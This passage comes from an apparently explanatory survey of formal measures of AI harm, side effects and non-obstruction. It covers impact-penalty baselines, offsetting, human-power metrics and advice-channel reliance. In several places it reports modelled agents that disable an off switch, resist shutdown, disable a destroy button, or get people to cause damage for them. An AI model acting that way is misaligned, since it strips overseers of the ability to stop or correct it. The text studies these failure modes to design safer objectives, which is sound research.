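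Beckers and colleagues consider no treatment a poor default because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. Richens and colleagues' agent also values recovery, so the objection applies only if λ is large enough. If the risky treatment were the only one available, the agent would compare 0.8 − 0.1λ with 0.5 and leave patients untreated once λ exceeded 3. The objection is serious at the values of 10 and 100 that Richens and colleagues use in their drug example, and they say that a fairly large λ is appropriate in medicine.

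Richens and colleagues reply that people normally call the mild treatment less beneficial for those 16 patients, not harmful. They also add a robber to the golf-clubs case. Eve plans to rob Bob, without Alice knowing, and the sight of a golf club would have scared her off. To count the robbery as a harm, the default utility has to be higher than Bob's utility after being robbed. But then Alice also harmed Bob by keeping her clubs, since giving them to him would have prevented the robbery. A default action avoids this result because each person can have a different one. Alice's is to keep her clubs, and Eve's is to leave Bob alone.

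Both definitions rank the mild treatment above the risky one, but some statisticians doubt that the difference should guide doctors at all. Patients who know nothing about their allergies have an 80% chance of survival with either treatment, so a rule based on average effects would give doctors no reason to prefer one. Beckers and colleagues describe a related dispute in which Dawid and Senn defend the standard practice of treating patients whenever the average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl want to consider the probability of harm separately.

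### Other agents' value functions

Harm to one patient is easier to define than harm to everyone who might use a room after the robot leaves. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose that an agent should count its effects on the well-being of others and on their ability to act. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, they add to its own reward, weighted by α₁, the term

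γ × α₂ × Σ over V of P(V) × V(s′).

Each value function V gives the total reward that somebody else can expect from that state onwards. P(V) is the probability that V is the right one, and γ is the discount factor. The weights α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients, determine how much the agent cares about itself and others.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next person in the room is the flower-lover, who loses 0.6 if the vase is broken, and a 50% chance that it is someone who doesn't care. With α₂ = 10 and no discounting, the robot loses 10 × ½ × 0.6 = 3 points by breaking the vase. If it would lose only 2 points by going round, it goes round. This calculation ignores the robot's own later use for the vase, unlike relative reachability and attainable utility preservation.

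Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested a version of the idea in a small simulated world where two agents need the same key to enter a factory. When the acting agent gives no weight to the other agent (α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0), it keeps the key, scoring −24 and leaving the other with −123. Returning the key would lower its own score by 1 point and raise the other's by 90, so a very small concern for the other agent, any α₂ above 1/90, is enough to make it return the key and prevent most of the damage. When α₂ exceeds 1, it lets the other agent go first.

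This agent tries to help as well as to avoid harm. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a more limited version that replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. The agent then loses reward for making others worse off but gains nothing for making them better off. In one of their examples, several agents take turns playing with a doll. The helpful version moves the doll closer to most of them, but the limited version leaves it in place because moving it would put it further from one of them.

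Someone still has to decide whose preferences count and how much. In another example, one agent owns a garden on the shortest path to the exit. An agent that gives the owner a coefficient of 0 walks through the garden, and one that uses 1 goes round it. An agent that uses 10 gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer route. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that they have not solved how to find a realistic set of value functions. If the value functions are wrong, designers may believe that a policy protects people when it doesn't.

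### When the safeguard repeats the mistake

Defenders of neutral measures see the reliance on human values as the main weakness of this approach. Turner argued in *Reframing Impact* that a safeguard that needs correct human values is likely to fail when the agent's objective is wrong.

In Richens and colleagues' penalised utility, V = U − λ × harm, the harm is calculated from the same U that the agent is maximising, so anything missing from U is also missing from the penalty. Suppose the designers' U covers the delivery of the box but leaves out the vase. The harm from breaking the vase is then 0, and so is the penalty, however large λ is. A penalty based on many arbitrary goals could still detect the breakage, since some of those goals would depend on an intact vase even if nobody had thought about vases. Lindner and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that value functions designed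 to separate good side effects from bad ones can be misspecified in the same way as the original reward.

The reply is strongest when the objective and the safeguard come from the same source. A hospital could instead take its AI's task reward from managers and its measure of harm from interviews with patients, and the two might not contain the same mistakes. A neutral measure also discourages the robot from destroying the virus and the plant from capturing carbon. Whether designers should accept that drawback depends on how much they trust their account of what people want.

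Lindner and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by treating a high impact score as a reason to ask the designer for feedback. A neutral formula would identify the large changes, and people would judge which of them were good. The laboratory robot would ask before destroying the virus, and the designer would presumably approve. This depends on the agent being able to wait, and on people understanding the consequences well enough to answer.

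### The same-policy test for harm

Richens and colleagues' basic formula passes the same-policy test. It uses the agent's action, the default action, a causal model and the affected person's utility. The agent can have any objective and need not know anything about that person's preferences. With standing still as the default, the hurried delivery robot and the robot built to destroy vases each do the flower-lover an expected harm of 0.6 by breaking the vase. If she hated the vase, both would score 0.

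The doctor and the passer-by get different scores for the same act because of their duties, not their aims. If their duties count as part of the world, the two cases take place in different worlds, and the formula still passes the test.

Beckers and colleagues' definition also passes the test, provided that whoever sets the default utility ignores the agent's aims. They apply it to a fatal heart attack, which has no aims, and stress that a doctor can harm a patient by accident. But the agent's options affect the score. The mild treatment harms 16 patients in 100 when the risky one is available and none when it isn't, so the test has to compare agents with the same options.

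Intention becomes relevant again when Richens and colleagues choose which causal routes to leave out. They compare two cases with the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and a distant shooter kills him painlessly first. They score the best outcome for Bob in each case as 2, the actual outcome as 1 and the worst as 0. If the formula leaves out the effect on Eve, the thief and the shooter each do harm of 2 − 1 = 1. If it includes that effect, it compares the actual outcome with the 0 Bob would otherwise have had, so neither does any harm.

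Richens and colleagues choose the score of 1 for the thief and 0 for the shooter because the shooter fired to prevent the torture. If another shooter fired in the same situations out of hatred for Bob, this reasoning would give the two shooters different scores, and the measure would fail the test. But Richens and colleagues also say that the two numbers measure different kinds of harm, and that the shooter's act is harmful in only one of these senses. An assessor could report both numbers for every shooter without asking why any of them fired, and the measure would then pass.

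## What counts as the world without the agent

Somebody must choose a baseline before an impact measure can produce a score, just as Richens and colleagues' formula for harm needs a default action. The designers of impact penalties hoped to avoid deciding what people owe one another, so they compared what happens when the agent acts with what would happen if it were absent or inactive. They found several ways to make this comparison, and each can make an agent behave badly.

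### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began work. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its latest one.

Suppose a robot starts work in a tidy room at noon. A child spills some juice, the robot moves a chair, and then it opens a window. Under the starting-state baseline, the juice, the chair and the window all count as changes. Under the inaction baseline, only the chair and the window do, because the child would have spilled the juice anyway. Under the stepwise baseline, only the window counts at this point, because the robot was already penalized for moving the chair.

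"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a special action that has the same effect as switching it off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. The two definitions may be equivalent in a toy world, but people might react differently to a robot standing motionless in the hall than to no robot at all.

### The sushi and the vase

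Krakovna and colleagues built two small simulated worlds to show what can go wrong. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt.

With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and the attainable utility penalty made the agent take the sushi away before the person could eat it. The plain future-task bonus also rewards this behaviour, which researchers call interference. With either inaction baseline, the person eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so the agent leaves it alone.

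A cruder measure, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, did not make the agent interfere even when the baseline was the starting state. The agent could not restore the starting state whatever it did, so it always received the maximum penalty and gained nothing by taking the sushi.

In the other world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With the inaction baseline, many versions of the penalty made the agent take the vase off, collect the points and put the vase back on the belt to break. This is offsetting, or undoing the effect of one's own action so that the final state matches the baseline. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact.

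For example, suppose the agent rescues the vase with 16 steps left and loses half a point for each step the vase is intact. If it leaves the vase on the floor, it finishes with 50 − 16 × 0.5 = 42 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks two steps after the rescue, it finishes with 50 − 2 × 0.5 = 49. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back because the agent loses points for the rescue only once. After that, the vase is off the belt in the comparison world too.

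| Baseline | What the agent did with the sushi | What the agent did with the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Took it away from the person | Rescued it and left it alone |
| Inaction | Left it alone | Under most formulas, rescued it and then put it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Left it alone | Rescued it and left it alone |

*The sushi column covers relative reachability and the attainable utility penalty.*

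The deviation measure also affected the result for the vase. Relative reachability did not cause offsetting when it counted only permanent losses. The agent could always put the vase back, so rescuing it made no state permanently unreachable and incurred no penalty. When relative reachability also counted gains, or gave less weight to states that took longer to reach, the agent put the vase back.

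The starting-state baseline did better in a third test, in which the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With that baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty, probably because disabling it was irreversible. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but not when they also counted gains.

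### Effects that arrive late

The simplest stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later in both the actual world and the comparison world. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing for the last step would not have saved it, so it breaks in both worlds and the agent receives no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this with inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. They run one forecast from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and compare them over all future steps. The value of a state s for one goal becomes

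rollout value(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ over k of γ^k × V(s after k steps of inaction),

where V is the attainable utility for that goal, k counts steps into the future, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the goal is to keep the vase whole, γ is 0.9, and the vase takes three steps to fall. The agent could still catch it as it falls, so V is 1 for three steps and 0 after that. The rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271. If the agent had held on to the vase, the rollout value would be 1. The penalty for letting go is therefore 1 − 0.271 = 0.729, even though V is still 1 when the vase leaves the agent's hand. Turner and colleagues had used a simpler version, which compares the two forecasts at a single future step and misses anything that happens later.

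This repair requires a model of how the world behaves when the agent is idle, but no information about why the agent dropped the vase or what the designer wanted.

### When an agent should undo its own work

Krakovna, who posts on the discussion site LessWrong as Vika, later argued that agents should sometimes offset their effects. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes a robot that has to open the front door to go to the store. One step later, the stepwise comparison world includes the open door, so the robot has no reason to close it, and strangers can walk in. The inaction baseline instead compares against a world where the door stayed shut, which gives the robot a reason to shut it on its way out.

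Inaction rollouts do not solve this problem, as her other example shows. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and then keeps moving at a constant speed unless it brakes. Ahead of it, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. With the rollout, the car receives the penalty for hitting the pedestrian as soon as it accelerates, because it would hit them if it did nothing more. Braking later does not remove this penalty. When the car reaches the light, driving on counts as doing nothing and adds no penalty, while braking may add one.

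Suppose reaching the destination is worth 10 points, the predicted collision carries a penalty of 6 and braking carries a penalty of 1. Running the light scores 10 − 6 = 4 points, while stopping and then driving on scores 10 − 6 − 1 = 3, so the car hits the pedestrian. With the inaction baseline, running the light still scores 4, but stopping scores nearly 10, because the pedestrian is unharmed in both worlds.

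Stuart Armstrong commented that this example shows why a measure needs to distinguish between killing a pedestrian and making a pigeon fly off the road. Vika replied that the baseline only has to give the car a reason to undo either effect. The deviation measure should make the pedestrian count for more, and measures based on options do this because a death eliminates more options.

Designers therefore face a trade-off. The stepwise baseline stops an agent from smashing the vase it has just rescued, but it also removes the agent's reason to shut the door. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to shut the door, but also a reason to smash the vase. The starting-state baseline avoids this trade-off but can lead the agent to take the sushi.

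Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, but rescuing the vase is the task itself. The agent's intentions are not enough to distinguish the two cases, because it intends both to open the door and to take the vase off the belt. Distinguishing them requires knowing which result the designer wanted to last.

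Vika suggests putting this information in the task reward. The agent could get 1 point for every step at which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it. In the earlier example, leaving the vase on the floor would then get 16 × (1 − 0.5) = 8 points, and putting it back would get 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. She thinks this is reasonable to ask of designers, who have to describe the task anyway.

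If designers can't write such a reward, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a task reward. After the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase, the comparison world begins with the vase already safe. This works only when rewards are occasional and the agent gets none for partial progress. It still requires inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end to catch delayed effects.

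Restarting the baseline can fail the same-policy test. Two robots that move identically but earn their rewards at different moments will be compared with different worlds, and may get different scores. The difference comes from what the designers rewarded, which is also what the robots are aiming for if their training worked. Turner has tried to discourage unwanted offsetting more directly, with a rule that checks each action against the agent's own goal.

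The inaction baseline is also harder to calculate than the stepwise one, because it depends on how long the agent has been running, whereas the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state. One solution is to calculate a single penalty at the beginning by simulating the agent's policy and comparing the result with a simulation in which the agent does nothing. Like non-obstruction, this judges the policy as a whole, but it requires a complete model of the environment.

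In the discussion under Vika's essay, Turner said he was also drawn to comparing each outcome with the current state. The problem with this baseline is that the agent is running now and could keep running, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large loss, and the agent would have a strong incentive to avoid shutdown.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

A reader asked Vika whether a baseline should reflect what ought to happen, since doing nothing can sometimes kill a pedestrian. She answered that the baseline describes what happens by default, so that the agent is not penalized for effects it did not cause. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

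This answer is less convincing once the agent is at work. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A crash would spill the coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it while driving normally. They suggest using "keep following the road" as the default, but say such a default is hard to define without tailoring it to the task. Turner suggested training a less capable policy to represent normal behaviour and comparing the agent with that.

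Both suggestions depend on someone's idea of how the job should normally go. The agent's intentions are still irrelevant, because the same default applies whether the driver spills the coffee carelessly or on purpose.

### Damage done through other people

People's reactions make it harder to say which effects belong to the agent. Suppose a robot moves a vase to a low shelf and a person then decides to smash it. The vase would have survived if the robot had done nothing, so the inaction baseline penalizes the robot for the person's decision. If the robot expects such penalties, it has a reason to stop people from making those decisions. Turner called this problem clinginess.

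One proposed counterfactual is meant to penalize the agent only for its own effects. For each step of its plan, the agent simulates stopping just before that step and stopping just after it. Any effect that appears only in the longer simulation is a candidate for the penalty. If a robot moves a vase and a person then chooses to smash it, the aim is to penalize the robot for moving the vase but not for the smashing.

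This version would also penalize a robot that pushes a vase off a table and catches it, because the vase would break if the robot stopped between the two actions. Turner therefore added the condition that an effect counts only if it also happens when the agent completes its plan. Each effect then counts once, and the robot isn't penalized for a vase it catches.

The addition creates a new problem. Turner later wanted impact measures to penalise plans that would do great damage if someone switched the agent off halfway through, and gave the example of juggling bombs. Counting only the effects of the completed plan would make a skilled bomb juggler look harmless. Inaction rollouts would penalise each throw, because they forecast what would happen if the juggler stopped.

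The main weakness of Turner's counterfactual, as he pointed out, is that it allows manipulation. If the agent is not penalized for what people do, it can get them to cause the damage for it. Without making a value judgement about acceptable influence, he could not find a way to distinguish a robot that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something harmless, after which a person happens to break a vase.

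Suppose two robots both put the vase on the low shelf, one to clear a path and the other because it expects an angry person to smash it. A rule that penalized only the second robot, because of its intention, would fail the same-policy test. Designers could instead penalize the agent for every human reaction it could have predicted. Both robots would then be penalized if both could see that the person was angry, whatever their aims. But this would also bring back the incentive to control people, unless the penalty for controlling them was larger than the penalty for whatever they would have done.

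Turner thought that a better solution, if there was one, might use something like the Shapley value. This is a formula from game theory that divides a total among several parties by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could join. Suppose the vase breaks only if the robot moves it and the person hits it, and its owner loses 0.6. In either order, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 0.6, so each is responsible for an average of 0.3.

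The formula does not refer to anyone's aims, but it doesn't solve the gunpoint case. The robot and the person are both necessary for the breakage, so each would again get 0.3, although few people would hold the person equally responsible. Non-obstruction avoids dividing responsibility because it counts the whole loss against the AI, including any part that other people cause by reacting to the AI.

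### When people would switch on another AI

A reader of Turner's essay on non-obstruction pointed out that people who find an AI turned off may restart it or start a similar one. The worlds with and without the AI would then be nearly the same. If the second AI also failed to start, people might try a third, and so on until they gave up.

Suppose a person's attainable utility for some goal is 50 with no AI and 20 with a particular harmful AI. The AI's impact should be 20 − 50 = −30. But if people would respond to the AI being off by switching on an almost identical one an hour later, the person's attainable utility with the AI off is also about 20. The measured impact is then about 0, and the harmful AI counts as non-obstructive. The same calculation would miss the benefits of a good AI.

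Turner replied that readers should interpret the "off" world reasonably, as one in which people pursue their goals using their own abilities. He also suggested limiting the comparison to about a month. This kind of limit helps in cases where people are already doomed.

A time limit alone works only if the replacement arrives after the limit expires. If people can restart an AI within an hour, the restarted AI can affect them for most of the month. Turner's requirement that people use their own abilities does more to stop the regress. It doesn't depend on the AI's intentions or on the designer's purpose for it, but someone has to decide which tools count as people's own abilities. A calculator presumably counts and a copy of the AI does not, but an older, weaker AI that people already rely on is harder to classify.

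Armstrong and Levinstein face the same problem with their unreliable wire. They want the signal to get through almost every time, so if it fails, people will probably suspect a fault and try again. They point to other work on how to stop the AI from considering these later attempts, but leave the details open. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people cannot tell whether it is on. People then cannot react to the AI simply being on, which leaves only the effects of its decisions.

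Their formula also depends on what the AI would predict if it learned that it was on or off, which can differ from what its activation causes. For example, if storms often cut the signal, learning that the AI was off would be evidence of a storm, so the comparison would include storm damage. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a causal comparison may be better for some purposes, but they use ordinary conditional probabilities for simplicity.

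### Inaction as a threshold for harm

Recent work uses the world without the agent to judge how well an agent performs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define the baseline value, V∅, as the value people can expect by their own preferences if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below V∅ is detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase may fall below it, but that is hardly a catastrophe, so they add another reference point called the orthogonal value, V⊥. This is the expected value of a very simply described course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

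V ≤ η × V⊥ + (1 − η) × V∅.

In their example, the world is a 48 by 48 grid, and people gradually move towards a square they like. V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5 if it is 3.9 or less. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the starting position, and the other 3.7 from progress people would make by themselves. An agent that achieved 5 would leave people worse off than if it had not been there, because they would lose about three quarters of the progress they could have made alone. It would still look useful compared with a world frozen in its starting state.

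Marklund and colleagues contrast their definition with impact penalties, which discourage an agent from departing from the baseline. Their definition counts a large change as detrimental only if people end up worse off by their own preferences. It therefore requires an account of human preferences, but not of the agent's aims. They also avoid defining their reference points by the aims of an imaginary agent. They reject the worst possible outcome as a reference point because it represents what a capable and malicious agent would achieve. They had previously considered the result of a highly competent agent pursuing an unrelated goal, but dropped it because the definition would have depended on what such an agent was likely to do.

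Marklund and colleagues also mention Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent with one that always hands its decisions to a human. On the winding road, this would mean giving a person the wheel, which is a safer default than letting go of it. Their own baseline requires a model of how the world changes when nobody deploys the agent. If people would deploy a similar agent instead, whoever builds the model has to decide whether to include that agent.

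## Which goals are counted and how well people can pursue them

An impact score depends on the baseline, which determines the two worlds being compared, and also on which goals are included in the set S and how well people would pursue them in each world. Turner's inequality, V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off), uses the human policy function pol(P) on both sides, and one commenter thought the inequality relied heavily on that function. An assessor who leaves out the AI's aims needs to know a great deal about people instead.

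### A goal that people would reach by mistake

Turner drew the line for the world without the AI as nearly flat. Joe Collman replied that this line probably has spikes too, because people may become very good at reshaping the world and still aim at the wrong target. They would then get an excellent result for a few goals and a poor one for the rest.

Collman's example of a wrong target is a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. Suppose S contains ten goals, including that utopia. Without the AI, people would mistakenly rush to build it, whichever of the ten goals they had. Their attainable utility would be 90 if their goal was the hairstyle utopia and 20 if it was any of the other nine.

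One AI, the adviser, persuades them to stop and think first. The delay slightly lowers the score for the hairstyle goal, to 89, but each of the other nine goals gets 70. Another AI, the accelerator, helps people rush ahead and adds a few comforts, so the hairstyle goal gets 92 and each of the others gets 25. The accelerator is non-obstructive, but the adviser is obstructive because 89 is less than 90, and a gain of 50 on each of the other nine goals cannot make up for a loss of 1 on the hairstyle goal.

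An AI that had to satisfy the inequality might even make the mistake permanent. If people would later notice their error and change course, the hairstyle goal would be less fully achieved. The AI could prevent this by taking irreversible steps before anyone had doubts, even though it knew that people would regret them. A mistake by somebody else's AI can also become permanent. Once that AI has begun building the utopia in a way that people cannot reverse, the hairstyle goal will be achieved very well with the non-obstructive AI off. The non-obstructive AI then has to leave the utopia alone, even if it could undo it.

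Giving good advice can also break the rule. Collman imagines two goals that people cannot yet tell apart. Their current plan is worth 100 for one goal and 40 for the other, and the AI knows a plan worth 99 and 95. For someone who thinks the two goals equally likely, the new plan raises the expected value from 70 to 97. But telling people about it would lower the value for the first goal from 100 to 99, so a non-obstructive AI cannot tell them.

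### Assuming that people know more

Collman first suggested comparing the AI with a world in which people know everything it knows. Well-informed people would not build the hairstyle utopia by mistake, so the spike might disappear. He dropped the idea during the discussion because it removes the guarantee for people as they are.

For example, suppose well-informed people would score 90 on some goal with an AI off. With it on, they would score 95 if they followed a difficult plan perfectly and 0 if they slipped once. They never slip, so the AI passes. Actual people would score 60 with the AI off. With it on, they would slip half the time and average ½ × 95 + ½ × 0 = 47.5. The AI makes them worse off, but the calculation misses the loss because it uses a better pol(P) than they have.

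Help that looks safe for any goal can also backfire when people make mistakes. Turner suggested that an AI could serve both a goal and its exact opposite by handing over money and shutting down. Collman imagined that people with the opposite goal use software with a hidden bug that ignores minus signs. They would then spend the money promoting what they wanted to prevent, and a larger gift would do more damage. Turner replied that the gift was an illustration and that he had not claimed it would help every possible person.

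Turner agreed that a non-obstructive AI can only preserve or improve on what people would do anyway, and that designers should aim higher. He disagreed that the default is so uneven. Each point on the graph shows what people would achieve if they tried their hardest for that particular goal, not how one final outcome scores on every goal. He expected people to find reasonable ways to pursue most goals. Another participant suggested that each goal might have its own spike, which would make the line flat again. Collman replied that this would require people to make mistakes of about the same size whatever they were aiming for, and he saw no reason to expect that.

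Collman and Turner later agreed that the problem was real and that a small margin would cover the likely cases. For example, an AI might pass if it preserves at least 98% of attainable utility for every goal. The adviser would then pass, because its 89 points exceed 98% of 90, which is 88.2. If the delay removed 5 points instead of 1, the adviser would get 85 and fail again, and an assessor would have to lower the threshold to about 94% for it to pass. Collman wanted a way to calculate the right margin for a given S but did not have one.

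Turner also reminded Collman that non-obstruction is not a rule for an AI to follow, just as Kepler's laws are not a method for getting to the Moon. This answers the worry about an AI that locks in mistakes to satisfy the rule, but it does not help an assessor who uses the inequality to choose between AIs, because the strict version still favours the accelerator over the adviser.

### Three ways to combine goals

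An assessor could combine the goals differently. The table adds a third AI, the builder, which does very well for eight ordinary goals but takes resources away from the hairstyle goal and ruins the tenth.

| | Hairstyle goal | Each of eight ordinary goals | Tenth goal | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 90 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 20 |
| Accelerator on | 92 | 25 | 25 | 31.7 | 25 |
| Adviser on | 89 | 70 | 70 | 71.9 | 70 |
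| Builder on | 60 | 90 | 0 | 78 | 0 |

If no goal may lose, only the accelerator passes. The builder has the best average, and the adviser has the best worst case. The same numbers therefore favor a different AI under each rule, and none of the rules depends on the AI's aims.

Collman at first preferred to add up attainable utility across all the goals, which amounts to choosing the best average. He later noted that this misses the point, because it looks nothing like corrigibility. The builder, for example, gets the highest average but leaves a person who turns out to have the tenth goal with nothing.

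An average also needs a weight for each goal. If the person has a 40% chance of having the tenth goal, and the other nine share the remaining 60% equally, the builder's average falls to 52 while the adviser's stays at about 71. The goals must also be measured on a common scale. If the hairstyle goal is measured in units ten times smaller, so that 89 becomes 890, the adviser's average rises to 152 and the builder's to 132. This reverses their order, although only the units have changed.

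The worst-case rule needs no weights, but it does need a common scale. It also becomes useless if S includes a goal that always gets 0, because every row then has a lowest value of 0. Turner's rule needs neither weights nor a common scale, because it compares each goal only with itself. A loss from 90 to 89 is still a loss when the units change. But without comparisons between goals, the rule gives no way to weigh that small loss against larger gains on other goals.

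### Changing a person's goals in a causal model

Carey and Everitt represent the interaction as a chain of five variables rather than with a single human policy function. The variables are the AI's first decision, the human's request, the AI's second decision, whether the AI shuts down, and the human's utility. In their chatbot example, the AI first decides whether to manipulate the user and later whether to obey.

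A rule determines the human's request from what the human can observe, and another determines the human's utility from what happens. To find out what would happen if the human had a different goal, Carey and Everitt replace the utility rule. They also replace the request rule to represent how the human would then behave. A policy is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if, after each one,

E[U] ≥ E[U if the AI shuts down],

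where U is the human's new utility.

This definition doesn't require the new behaviour to suit the new goal. A user might come to hate the chatbot but be too absorbed in the conversation to ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt's theorem linking non-obstruction to obedience and vigilance covers only changes that preserve vigilance. It therefore excludes this user, which means that human competence limits which changes count.

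Vigilance is a weaker requirement than good planning. Someone who always requests shutdown is vigilant, and the test is based only on what the human can observe. Suppose a chatbot's next plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −6 to the user, and the chatbot hides which it is. Continuing is worth −2 on average, so a vigilant user always stops it and gets 0. If the chatbot revealed the plan, the user could stop only the bad ones and would get ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 on average.

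An AI that is obedient and cautious and ensures vigilance shuts down whenever that would be better for the human. The disobedient chatbot described earlier also does this, but only for its user's present values, so obedience protects people across a wider range of changes in their values. An AI that is uncertain about people's values is less able to behave like that chatbot. Carey and Everitt prove that, under some further conditions, such an AI can shut down whenever it should only by letting people give informed instructions and following them.

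The theorem requires vigilance to be certain. If even one lapse is possible, the AI is obstructive for some goal. Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that vigilance depends on the human's true utility, so designers cannot fully check it without knowing what the human wants. Checking obedience does not require this knowledge, although designers still have to define what counts as shutting down.

### Counting the goals that a person can reach

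Other researchers have tried to measure how much people can achieve without asking which goals they have. In Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. These are the human's possible goals, unlike the auxiliary goals in attainable utility preservation, which the agent itself could pursue. A person's power is

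power = log₂ (Σ over g of V(g)^ζ),

where V(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they had it. The exponent ζ is above 1, and 2 is a typical choice. Someone who can reliably reach any one of four goals has a power of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

V(g) depends on a model in which a person acts partly from habit and partly by choosing among actions, and is more likely to choose actions that look better. The person also expects the robot to take the worst action it has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this pessimism to give the robot a reason to make commitments, and do not claim that it is realistic.

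A robot might have two unlabelled buttons, one for tea and one for coffee. Each button always produces its drink, but the person fears that either might produce nothing and chooses at random. They have a ½ probability of achieving each goal, so their power is log₂ (2 × ½²) = −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, the buttons still produce the same drinks, but a careful person always gets the one they want, and their power rises to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

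Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from a list of desirable properties. They replace V(g) with C(s, g), the person's ability to reach goal g from state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g,

C(s, g) = γ × E[C(next state, g)] if it doesn't and the game continues,

C(s, g) = 0 if the game has ended without reaching g.

Here γ is a discount factor, as in relative reachability. The robot needs a model of how a person would act with each possible goal, including their mistakes and their reactions to what the robot has done so far, but it does not try to infer which goal anyone actually has.

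Suppose a robot offers a menu on which each item satisfies a different goal. A larger menu serves more goals but makes people more likely to choose the wrong item. With ζ = 2, the best menu has about e^β − 1 items, where β measures how accurately people choose. The robot would offer about 19 items to people with β = 3 and about 6 to people with β = 2.

A robot might also ask people to confirm an order. Heitzig and Potham find that asking once is best if people make a mistake 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. Their formula gives a goal-reaching ability of about 0.89 without confirmation, 0.96 with one confirmation and slightly less than that with two, since people also make mistakes when confirming. A robot that assumed people never made mistakes would not have this reason to ask.

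This measure treats differences between goals and differences between people in opposite ways. For one person, an exponent above 1 favours making some goals very reliable. If the figures in the table of ten goals are percentages, the formula with ζ = 2 gives 0.2 bits with the AI off, 0.5 for the accelerator, 2.4 for the adviser and 2.8 for the builder. The builder wins even though it makes the tenth goal impossible. Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power with

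total = −log₂ (Σ over people of 2^(−ξ × power)),

which gives most weight to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, no gain for one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. With ξ = 2, even unlimited gains for three others cannot make up for it. The formula therefore protects the weakest person but not each person's least attainable goal.

A robot that maximised this total, even softly, could also resist some kinds of human control. In one of Heitzig and Potham's small models, the person has a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings of the model, the robot disables the destroy button because being destroyed would permanently deprive the person of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects the person to use either button too often or its help is too valuable. By Carey and Everitt's theorem, this robot would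 presumably be obstructive if pressing the destroy button counts as a request to shut down.

All these results depend on the model of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot's training could give it convenient but inaccurate models and sets of goals, leading to wishful thinking. It would then overestimate what people can do with its help, the same error that arose when the comparison assumed perfectly informed people.

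### What a person can guarantee

Heitzig and Potham's measure adds up attainment across goals. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, rejects measures that average over a distribution of goals, because a person has one utility function and because critics of earlier theorems about power-seeking argue that the results depended largely on the choice of distribution. Oberman instead considers every possible utility function separately.

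The setting is an AI that can only give advice. At each step, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise acts on their own plan. For a utility function u, the value that the person can guarantee is

W(u, ε) = max over the person's plans of min over the AI's messages of V(u).

For example, suppose a driver's own best route is worth 1 and the route from the worst advice is worth 0. If she follows advice 30% of the time, she can guarantee 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The figure is still 0.7 if the AI always recommends the best route, because Oberman measures her power against what the AI could do to her, even if it never does it. This follows a republican account of freedom, on which people subject to someone else's arbitrary will are not free.

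Reliance on advice can grow with use:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly a message encourages it. If ε starts at 0.3, with δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, it rises to 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355, and the driver's guarantee falls to 0.645. She still wants to reach the same places, but she overrules the AI less often.

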